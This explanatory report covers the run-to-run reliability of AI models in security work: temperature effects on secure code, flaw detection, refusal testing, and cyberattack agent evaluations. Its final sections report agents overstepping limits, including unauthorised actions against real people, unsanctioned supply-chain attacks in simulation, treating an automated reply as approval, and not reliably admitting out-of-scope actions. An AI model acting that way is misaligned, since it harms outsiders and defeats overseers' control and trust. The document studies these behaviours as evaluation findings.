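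Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences in results after the prompts were changed. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each unchanged prompt at a temperature of zero, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. These results were far steadier than those of the hosted GPT-4 in the bug-repair study, which differed for seven of 20 programs. The prompt changes did more harm than good overall, particularly for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and changes in the middle of a prompt tended to do the most harm. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three models.

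The team also tried to predict the outcome before a model wrote any code, using its internal state after it had read the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.753 for flaws caused by missing checks on input and 0.674 for flaws caused by one local choice, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe option. This suggests that local choices depend somewhat more on what happens while the model is writing, which is when temperature acts. That doesn't fully agree with the results of Lee and colleagues, who found the largest temperature effect for injection flaws, a problem with input.

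Changing the wording of a prompt can also have more effect than changing the temperature. Flood added "write secure code" to the prompts for nine models. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 55.9% to 61.7% but lowered CodeLlama 34B's from 60.3% to 53.9%, and seven of the nine models did worse with it. These two changes are about twice as large as the biggest temperature effect in the same study. A developer who tunes the temperature and then rewrites the prompt may therefore lose what the tuning gained.

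### Why the results conflict

The number of samples doesn't explain the conflict between the two main studies. With 81 programs at each temperature, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and seven of the eight original models that Lee and colleagues tested gained more than 30 points. They also repeated their key experiments with five random seeds and report that results varied by less than 2.1 points. *DeepGuard* used 100 programs per task, so its result is unlikely to be chance either, although a different choice of tasks might have changed it.

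The range of temperatures doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results either, because both tested 0.4 and 0.8. Between those settings, the original models in the first study gained about 14 points on average, while the hardened model in the second lost about 6.

The definition of success explains part of the difference. *DeepGuard* also reports the share of secure programs among the distinct ones that compile, whether or not they pass the functional tests. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 still improved this score, from 88.7% to 93.2%, but the gain was 4.5 points instead of the 11.8 measured with the functional tests included.

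Flood's results suggest that omitting a functional test is not enough to produce a large benefit from high temperatures. CodeLlama 34B gained only 1.3 points between temperatures of 0 and 1 in Flood's study, whereas Lee and colleagues measured a gain of 37 points for CodeLlama 7B. One important difference is that Lee and colleagues counted programs that didn't compile as failures, while Flood describes no such check.

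Differences between the models are another possible explanation. Hardening is meant to make safe code the most probable output, so hardened models should do better at a low temperature. The *DeepGuard* result fits this, but the results for the prompt-tuned models in the other study don't. Prompt-tuning should also have made safe code more probable, yet those models gained 53 points from the higher temperature, compared with 34 for the originals, and did slightly worse than the originals at a temperature of zero.

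Security training seems unlikely to make greedy decoding less secure. A simpler explanation is that greedy decoding often made these older models repeat lines or stop early, which left programs that didn't compile. The published figures neither confirm nor rule this out for most of the models. If it is right, much of the large gain came from avoiding a fault of older models and would not carry over to recent ones. Flood's much smaller effect on newer models supports this explanation.

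*DeepGuard* gives the more useful evidence for a developer who will use the first program a model writes, because it counts only programs that work. It supports using a low temperature with a hardened model. For ordinary recent models, the evidence suggests that temperature changes security by a few points at most, but it doesn't establish whether raising the temperature helps or hurts.

A developer who generates several programs and keeps the best may do better with a higher temperature. If the 69% success rate at temperature 0.8 applied to every task, three independent attempts would include a good program 97% of the time. At 0.1, the rate would stay at 81% however many attempts the developer made if the model always succeeded on the same 81% of tasks and always failed on the rest. The higher temperature would then give better results, but only if the developer had tests that could identify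 the good program.

Lee and colleagues follow the same logic when they measure ordinary coding ability on HumanEval, using a temperature of 0.2 when a model has one attempt and 0.6 when it has ten. But choosing among several attempts can't explain the conflicting security results, because both teams report how often a single program succeeds.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would change only the temperature. Every run would use the same model, prompts, maximum length and serving software, with either the same batch size or batch-invariant software to limit the effects of rounding. Top-k and top-p would also stay the same. Lee and colleagues set top-k to 50 and top-p to 0.95, while *DeepGuard* reports only a top-p of 0.95.

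The researchers would test the original and hardened versions of the same model at the same temperatures, including zero, 0.1 and 1, to see whether hardening reverses the effect of temperature. They should also test at least one of the older models alongside recent ones, to check whether the large gain at high temperatures depends on the model's age. The recent ones would mostly have to be open-weight, since several providers no longer let customers change the temperature.

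Each program needs a functional test and a security test that runs the code, like those Sternfeld and colleagues used. The results should separately count programs that work and are secure, work but are vulnerable, run but do the wrong thing, or don't compile. A single security score can rise because a model adds protections or because it stops writing the risky part of the program, and only separate counts would distinguish the two. Testing a few harmless rewordings of every prompt would show whether the best temperature depends on the wording.

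Smaller differences between temperatures take more programs to detect. Researchers would need about 1,500 programs at each of two temperatures to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The 108 tasks used by Sternfeld and colleagues, with 14 programs per task, would be enough. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.6 points in Flood's results would take about 100,000 programs at each temperature.

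## Asking the same security question many times

Many security tasks require a model to make a judgement instead of writing a program, such as deciding whether code contains a flaw, whether an account deserves trust or whether to refuse a request. Researchers can measure how dependable these judgements are by asking the same question several times. The answers often change from run to run even when the model's average score doesn't, and the most consistent model is not always the most accurate.

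### Looking for the same flaw three times

SecLLMHolmes, a 2023 benchmark, was an early test of this kind. Its developers asked models the same flaw-finding questions repeatedly, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0, and reported that the answers were not deterministic. Those models are long out of date.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four real plugins for WordPress, which runs over 42% of all websites. Each plugin had one publicly documented flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The models searched each plugin's full source code with five prompts. The shortest prompt began "Find vuln." Two others asked for anything in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web security risks, and the last two named the type of flaw to look for.

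The researchers tested each model on 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, running each combination three times. They used the developers' command-line tools for Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and OpenCode for the three open-weight models, all with default options. A run counted as a detection only if the model's report described the known flaw correctly. In the table below, consistency is the share of a model's 20 combinations that had the same result in all three runs.

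| Model | Detection rate in each round | Average | Consistency | Found at least once in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55%, 70%, 65% | 63% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, 50%, 45% | 48% | 95% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50%, 35%, 60% | 48% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45%, 50%, 45% | 47% | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35%, 30%, 45% | 37% | 50% | 55–70% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 35% | 50% | 55–65% |

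The last column is calculated from the published figures. Gemini, for example, detected the flaw in 29 of 60 runs, and its result changed between rounds in only one of the 20 combinations. It must therefore have found the flaw in all three rounds for nine combinations, in two rounds for one, and in no rounds for the other ten.

No model was fully consistent. Gemini came closest, but it detected much less than Claude because it missed the flaw in every run for half of its combinations. Claude's results varied between runs in five combinations, and in each of those at least one of the three runs found the flaw.

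Identical scores can conceal inconsistent results. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in exactly seven of 20 combinations in each of the three rounds, but half of its combinations had mixed results across rounds. No model found the flaw in one of the plugins. On the other three plugins, Qwen 3.5 succeeded in 47% of runs, and all three rounds agreed in a third of the combinations, compared with the quarter expected from tossing a fair coin.

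A single round can also produce a wrong ranking of the models. MiniMax tied with Qwen 3.5 at 35% in the second round, well behind Gemini and GPT-5.4. In the third round it scored 60% and placed second, behind Claude.

### What the extra runs cost

Inconsistency can help a team that wants to find as many flaws as possible. At least one of three Claude runs found the known flaw in 75% of combinations, compared with 63% for an average single run. Three runs of Gemini raised its rate only from 48% to 50%. Qwen 3.5 had the lowest average but found the flaw at least once in more combinations than Gemini did.

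However, every extra run produces more findings to check. The 360 runs produced over 1,600 findings, and one of Claude's reports listed 48. Neef and colleagues checked only whether the known flaw was among them, so the study doesn't show how many of the other findings were real. A team that keeps every finding from three runs might spend most of its time on false alarms.

Naming the type of flaw in the prompt generally led to more detections than asking an open question, and for Claude and Qwen it also led to fewer unrelated findings. Longer, more detailed instructions had little effect overall. A team could therefore use its runs to ask about different flaw types, one per prompt, instead of repeating one broad question.

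The study covers only four known flaws, so its ranking of the models is uncertain. Usage limits forced the researchers to spread the runs over several weeks, and they couldn't tell whether this affected the results. Some of the variation between rounds could therefore come from changes to the services rather than sampling.

### Comparing the wording of answers

Researchers can easily check whether a report mentions a known flaw. Answers to open questions, such as how to secure a server, are harder to compare because two good answers can use different words. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, tried to measure the consistency of such answers automatically. They took 40 questions from a list of cybersecurity job interview questions. Thirty-three asked for information, such as what a firewall is, and seven described a situation, such as receiving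 a suspicious email from a bank.

The researchers asked each model the same question several times and compared every pair of answers using four measures of text similarity, two that depended on word order and two that mostly ignored it. A question counted as consistent if at least 80% of the pairs passed, and a model did if at least 80% of the questions were consistent.

Whether a model passed depended heavily on the threshold the researchers set. At the loosest threshold, most models passed when a pair of answers had to satisfy one to three of the four measures, but none passed when it had to satisfy all four. At the strictest threshold, no model passed. On the information questions, GPT-4o mini averaged about 89 out of 100 on the two measures that mostly ignored order, but 30 and 47 on the two that depended on it.

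The low scores are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models are "untrustworthy and unreliable for cybersecurity". When they read the Cohere model's answers to a low-scoring question, they found the same explanations at different lengths. Text similarity can also miss a dangerous difference, as with "Block this address" and "Do not block this address", which share most of their words but give opposite advice.

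Models scored lower on most measures for the situation questions, which may mean that they are less consistent when a question calls for judgement. But there were only seven such questions, so a few unusual ones could have caused the difference.

Two older models, Bloom and Meta's OPT, returned the same text every time. The other models, when asked to check the answers, agreed least with those from Bloom and OPT. When asked about the "CIA triad", a security term for confidentiality, integrity and availability, OPT wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency, and repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake because the answer never changed.

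### When people compare the meaning

An earlier study, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024), had people judge the meaning of the answers and found much more consistency. The researchers asked GPT, Gemini and Llama questions that ordinary users might have about passwords, scams or antivirus software. They put seven questions to each model five times, and two researchers rated how similar each group of five answers was. Of the 21 groups, 20 were "mostly similar", one was "insufficiently similar" and none was "completely similar".

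Rewording the questions had only a slightly larger effect. The researchers compared the answers to 10 questions with the answers to 42 paraphrases based on Google's search suggestions. Across the three models, the answers were insufficiently similar in 14 of the 126 comparisons.

These results are the main evidence against the view that security answers are generally unstable. They conflict less with the text-similarity study than the two conclusions suggest, since an answer can keep its meaning while its wording changes. Models should also be more consistent when answering short questions with well-known answers than when searching thousands of lines of code.

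The evidence for stability is limited. If one question in ten had unstable answers, a random sample of seven would include no such question 48% of the time. The answers averaged about 335 words, so two could be mostly similar and still differ on the one step that matters. After this test, the researchers decided that one answer per question was enough for the rest of their study.

In that larger study, the researchers rated one GPT answer to each of 900 questions. GPT was completely accurate 73% of the time, partly accurate 26% of the time and mostly wrong 1% of the time. Many of the errors followed a pattern shared by all three models. For example, the models advised people to change their passwords regularly, which official US guidance no longer recommends, and treated a padlock icon in the browser as a sign that a website was safe. A user who asked again to check the advice would probably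 have got the same mistake.

### Whether two programs do the same thing

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of comparing text. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two pieces of code were clones, meaning copies or code that does the same job. A security team might use such a test to find other copies of a function it knows is vulnerable.

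The consistency test used 1,400 pairs of Java programs written for programming competitions, half of which were clones. The researchers submitted every pair five times with each of four prompts. They tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and the highest available value, which was 2 for Llama 3.1 and 1 for the others. A fifth model, o3-mini, didn't accept a temperature setting.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave the same judgement in all five submissions for over 90% of pairs in nearly every test, and o3-mini did so with every prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was much less stable. At least 40% of its judgements had changed by the fifth submission, and about 80% had changed with one prompt.

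The table shows how many percentage points the average consistency rate moved when the researchers changed either the temperature or the prompt.

| Model | Effect of temperature, depending on the prompt | Effect of the prompt, depending on the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.1 to 7.8 | 2.4 to 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.5 to 7.1 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 or less | 18.0 to 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 to 29.8 | 41.5 to 42.4 |

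The prompt mattered far more than the temperature for the two smaller models, Mistral and Llama. For the two GPT models, both effects were small, and the effect of temperature was similar to that of the prompt or larger. Zhu and colleagues' general conclusion that the prompt matters more therefore rests mostly on the results for Mistral and Llama. The prompts also differed in more than wording. One asked only for a yes or no on whether the programs solved the same problem, while the others asked the model to reason about similarity first.

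Changes in individual judgements hardly affected the overall scores. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported clones that are real) and recall (the share of real clones that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Llama 3.1's score, out of a maximum of 1, varied by about 0.03 across the five submissions, although at least 40% of the judgements changed. When the model missed a clone it had previously detected, it usually detected another it had previously missed, so the changes cancelled out. The steady score therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular function is a copy of a vulnerable one.

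A model could answer consistently and still perform poorly. With one prompt, GPT-4o mini was right every time it reported a clone but found only 22% of the real ones, for an F1 score of 0.36. A different prompt raised the score to 0.83.

The competition programs may also have been unusually easy. On code from open-source projects, o3-mini's F1 score was 0.52 lower on average. Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the consistency test on that code, and harder comparisons might have produced less stable answers.

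These consistency figures can't be compared directly with those for the WordPress plugins because the number of runs differs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. The same model therefore looks less reliable when it is tested with five runs.

### Temperature and judgements of trust

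Lowering the temperature made answers more consistent in a study of trust between accounts, but didn't reliably make them more accurate. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a network of people who had rated one another and asked how far one person should trust another. Online marketplaces can use such estimates to help detect fraud.

The researchers ran the temperature test on their hardest task, in which two people are connected only through others. If Ana trusts Ben at level 5 and Ben trusts Dan at level 2, the study's rule limits Ana's trust in Dan to 2, the lowest level in the chain. If another chain runs from Ana to Dan through Carla with levels 4 and 3, its limit is 3, and the correct answer is the range from 2 to 3.

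The researchers ran this task five times at each temperature and counted a question as inconsistent if any of the five answers differed. Lower temperatures produced fewer inconsistent questions, but temperature had no clear relationship with accuracy across the models. The more accurate models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, also gave more consistent answers.

Wang and colleagues used these results to justify running their other tests at a temperature of zero. This is reasonable for an experiment that others will want to repeat, but the setting doesn't correct the model's wrong answers.

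Even at a temperature of zero, the choice of solved examples in the prompt affected the results. In tests on real data, the researchers included three examples in each prompt and ran the test five times with different examples. DeepSeek-V3's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.061 across the five runs on ratings from a Bitcoin trading platform, and between 0.006 and 0.009 on three other networks, whose ratings had no dates.

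Some temperature tests are too small to support a conclusion. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, a system that turns written reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. Its temperature test used one report and two runs per setting. If a setting caused a bad rule in 30% of runs, there would be a 49% chance that neither run produced one.

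### Taking a vote

If single answers vary, a team can ask several times and take the most common one. For a yes-or-no question, suppose that each answer is correct with probability p and that the answers are independent. A majority of three is correct if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With p at 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. With p at 0.4, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35%. More votes strengthen both effects:

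| Accuracy of one answer | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting therefore helps when the model is right more than half the time and hurts when it is usually wrong. This depends on the model's accuracy on the particular question, which a benchmark average doesn't show. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of half its questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over three answers raises accuracy to 97% on the first group but lowers it to 22% on the second, so overall accuracy falls slightly, to 59%.

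Taking a majority vote is also a poor way to find flaws, because it discards correct findings that appear only once. In the WordPress study, the published totals imply that Claude found the known flaw in at least two of three rounds in 13 of 20 combinations. That is 65%, slightly better than the 63% average for a single round but worse than the 75% from keeping every finding. If someone can test each finding, it makes more sense to keep them all. A majority vote is better suited to questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a login looks suspicious.

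An answer is usually more trustworthy when all three responses agree on it than when they split two to one. A system can also decline to act when the responses disagree, as a later section explains.

### Errors that every run shares

The formula for voting assumes that errors are independent, but runs of the same model share its training, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. In the extreme case where every run gets the same 30% of questions wrong, voting leaves the accuracy at 70%.

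Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that every run gets the same 20% of questions wrong and has an 87.5% chance of being right on each of the others. A single answer is still right 70% of the time, but three votes raise the accuracy to 77% instead of 78%. The gap widens with more votes, because the accuracy can never rise above 80%.

The WordPress study included an error of this kind. One plugin, Responsive Lightbox, contained a flaw that let an attacker hide a malicious script in a comment. All six models missed it with all five prompts in all three rounds, a total of 90 failures. The plugin neutralised dangerous characters in the comment, then edited the result in a way that undid the protection. According to their reasoning logs, the models that examined this code noticed the first step and concluded that the comment was safe.

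Using different models would not have helped in this case, because they all made the same mistake. The flaw required a site owner to turn on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore the code. Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, would not have caught the error either, because it missed all four known flaws with its free rules.

Models can also accept another model's error when they check its answer. Patwardhan and colleagues asked models what to do about an e-card from a friend that requires opening an attachment. OPT answered that it had to click on the attachment. Gemini, GPT-3.5, Cohere and Llama 3 had recognised the risk in their own answers but accepted OPT's answer as correct when asked to check it. Only GPT-4o mini identified it as wrong.

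In a vote on whether OPT was right, the models approved its unsafe advice, even though at least four of the seven gave safe advice in their own answers. Collecting those answers before showing the models anyone else's would have given a better result here. Teams that combine several models should therefore ask each one the original question, not just whether it agrees with a proposed answer. It's unclear from one example how often this matters, but the precaution takes little extra effort.

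### Repeating requests that a model should refuse

Tests of refusals, which record whether a model turns down a harmful request, raise the same measurement problem.

A December 2025 study tested four models on 876 prompts and counted those for which the model's decision changed between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. As described earlier, rounding can change some decisions even at temperature 0.

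Studies that report an average find much smaller effects. In an April 2026 study, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. SORRY-Bench, a set of refusal tests from 2024, also found little variation in overall scores.

The same model can produce both kinds of result. Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts. At a temperature of 0, the model always complies with 50 of them and always refuses the rest, so its failure rate is 5% and no decision changes. At a temperature of 1, it complies with those 50 prompts 80% of the time. It also complies with another 150 prompts 20% of the time and still refuses the remaining 800.

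The expected number of failures at the higher temperature is then 40 from the first group and 30 from the second, a failure rate of 7%. If the outcomes are independent, about 95% of runs will have a failure rate between 5.9% and 8.1%, so the average looks steady. But in a test with five runs, about 134 of the 1,000 prompts will produce both a refusal and a harmful answer.

The prompts that fail also change from run to run. Of the 70 prompts expected to fail in one run, only about 38 would fail again in the next. Developers who fixed only the failures from a single run would miss many prompts that the model happened to refuse that time.

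The average rises only slightly because new refusals partly offset the new failures, much as opposite changes cancelled out in Flood's security scores. The number of changed decisions includes both kinds of change.

Counting changed decisions also doesn't show how often each prompt fails. A prompt that fails once in five runs counts the same as one that fails four times, although the second is much more dangerous. A prompt that fails every time isn't counted at all, because its decision never changes. A useful safety report would therefore give the number of failures for each prompt along with the overall rate.

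The number of runs limits what testing can show. If a model complies with a certain prompt 20% of the time, five independent runs will all end in refusal 33% of the time. A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once, or 29 runs if it complies only 10% of the time.

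## Repeated runs of agents that act over many steps

Repeated runs of an agent can differ more than repeated single answers, because the model reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Suppose a company runs a security agent twice on the same suspected break-in. In one run the agent opens the login records first, and in the other it opens the network traffic. From the second step onwards, the model has different evidence in each run, and setting the temperature to zero at that point would not remove the difference. The agent may also change the system it is investigating, for example by restarting a server and erasing evidence that a later step needs.

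The results can also help the agent recover from a poor start. Suppose it starts with the login records in half its runs and with the traffic in the other half. If it solves the case in 90% of the runs that start with the login records and 30% of those that start with the traffic, it solves 60% overall. Now suppose that in half of the failing traffic runs, the agent notices it is stuck and switches to the login records, then succeeds 90% of the time. The overall rate rises to about 76%. The compounding limit from an earlier section covers only how often two runs match at every step. Researchers have to repeat the whole task to learn how often both runs succeed.

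### Four hundred runs against one machine

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026), Erdem ran four models as attacking agents, 100 times each, against an isolated test machine that the researcher controlled. The machine had three deliberately weak services, and a run was a full success if the agent broke into all three. Each run could last up to 25 rounds. In each round, the model proposed a command, and a control program executed it and returned the output to the model.

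| Model | Temperature | Runs that broke into all three services | Runs that broke into at least one | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 85 | 92 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 61 | 69 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3 | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.3 | 25 | 79 | 69 |

The ranking depends on what counts as success. GPT-4o mini came third on full successes, but it broke into at least one service in every run. A defender who can't tolerate a single break-in would consider it the most dependable attacker of the four.

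The models also failed in different ways. Qwen declared the job finished too soon in 52 runs, usually after one or two services, and gave up within three rounds in another 20. GPT-4o mini ran out of rounds in 23 runs and declared the job finished too soon in 21. Gemini rarely failed, but in eight runs it gave up at the start because the machine seemed to be switched off. More rounds might help GPT-4o mini, while Qwen would probably benefit more from a program that checks whether the job is done.

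Memory may matter too. Qwen had the full history of each run, while the three hosted models had only their instructions and about the last five exchanges. Qwen used information from one service against another in 57% of runs, and Claude and Gemini never did. But longer memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini did this in 49% of runs with the same short memory as Claude and Gemini.

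All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The control program also prompted the models to move on when they repeated themselves, which probably made the runs more similar and more successful than they would have been otherwise.

### An outage that looked like refusals

All 39 of Claude's failures followed errors at Anthropic's servers, which reported being overloaded on 91 of 1,135 requests. The control program recorded each error as a refusal instead of retrying the request, and it ended the run if the error came after the first two rounds. An early draft of the paper therefore reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs, apparently at random.

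Erdem corrected this after reading the logs. Every supposed refusal contained the same server message and arrived in about half a second, while real answers took 2.2 to 5 seconds. Other customers reported the same errors at the time. Claude's success rate against the web service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50 as the errors accumulated.

After the correction, the study had no refusals in 400 runs. The models might still refuse such work under other conditions, since the prompt in this study described an authorised security test and the control program was set to repeat the authorisation if a model refused in the first two rounds.

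The correction also changes how reliable Claude looks. Errors affected 42 of its runs, and three of those succeeded anyway. The other 58 runs all succeeded, which is better than Gemini's 85 out of 100. The 61% figure describes how the model and the service performed together during those seven hours, and only in that sense is Erdem right that the outage did not bias it. It is far too low as an estimate of how often the model succeeds when it gets to finish. The 58 error-free runs may slightly overstate Claude's reliability, because runs in which the model struggled took longer and had more chances to hit an error, but this effect would have to be very large to explain a perfect record.

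A security team needs both figures. An agent that stops halfway through removing an intruder has failed, whatever the cause, but the team can retry the request if the server was overloaded, while a refusal needs a different remedy.

### Less variety at a higher temperature

Claude's temperature of 1.0 was also a mistake. Erdem meant to run every model at 0.3, but the control program sent Anthropic no temperature, so Claude ran at its default. Claude still produced the fewest distinct strategies. Two runs counted as having the same strategy if they went through the same stages in the same order, even if the individual commands differed.

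The outage lowered Claude's count by cutting 32 runs short after a few almost identical rounds. In the other 68 runs, Claude had at most 27 strategies, or 0.40 per run. That is still below Gemini's 0.48, so the outage does not explain the result. The temperature does not explain it either, since it would normally be expected to raise the count. At 0.3, Claude would probably have varied even less.

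The comparison therefore shows that one model at a high temperature can follow a steadier plan than other models at a low temperature. No model ran at two temperatures, so the comparison can't show how temperature affects an agent, including whether raising it makes the agent more consistent.

Several other differences could explain Claude's low count. The prompt listed the stages in order, and Claude's successful runs mostly followed that list. Claude averaged 11 rounds per run and GPT-4o mini averaged 24, and longer runs have more chances to differ. Claude also varied its commands more than its plan. The entropy of its commands, which rises with variety, was 5.13, compared with 4.57 for Gemini and 5.16 for Qwen. The higher temperature may have changed Claude's commands at each stage without changing the order of the stages.

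Runs can vary and still succeed. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 56 runs and took a different route each time. This variation helps a company test its own defences, since repeated tests will cover more routes, but it also makes an attacker harder to recognise from a fixed sequence of actions.

### What ten attempts can show

Tests of newer models use longer tasks and far fewer runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of the same model finished in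 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method works badly with few runs. After ten successes in ten, for example, it gives a range from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

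$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the numerator is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the denominator is the same, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

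Any true rate between 31% and 60% fits both results, so the two versions could be equally good. If they were, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. However, two models can differ even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for 3 and 9 successes out of 10 overlap slightly, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

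Another result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

More runs would narrow the intervals, but slowly. Near a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points with 10 runs, 17 with 30 runs and 10 with 100 runs. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as 75% against 35%, but often not enough for a moderate one.

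Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, so its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have averaged only about 12 steps in the others. A few hard steps in the second half may have stopped most attempts, although seven unfinished attempts are too few to be sure.

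Some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. The network also had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the same success rate might not hold against a real company.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had finished a harder AISI network, Zero Energy, in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, not counting one that an infrastructure fault ended early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never finished it. This gap is much too large to be chance if Sol had a similar number of attempts. But the Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is still 76% to 100%, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 about 7% of the time.

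The test conditions also favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that the network had automated protection but no security team. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only after breaking in.

### How often agents went beyond their task

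An agent can finish a task and still be unreliable if it does something outside its instructions along the way. In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of what it calls cheating in its cyber tests, meaning actions outside the scope of the task. All five models tried it in some runs, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. The Wilson intervals for those two rates are 6–11% and 11–18%, so the difference is probably real.

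AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, but most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by 122 would exaggerate how many runs went wrong. A later section discusses these actions.

| Model | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | Wilson interval |
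|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 1–15% |
| Five other models combined | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so the output of one run in effect became part of the context of another.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

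AISI then tested for this behaviour in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so no action could reach the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the results. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed attacks as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, each must have had at least 48 to produce these percentages. Even with 48 runs each, the intervals for the two rates would be 18–43% and 2–17%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

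Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A vague answer that would be harmless in a chat could therefore change everything the agent did next. It helped when AISI stated more clearly that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

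OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be correct, because AISI built its scenarios around earlier incidents in cyber tests, while most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone. Models may also behave differently if they notice that a situation is simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

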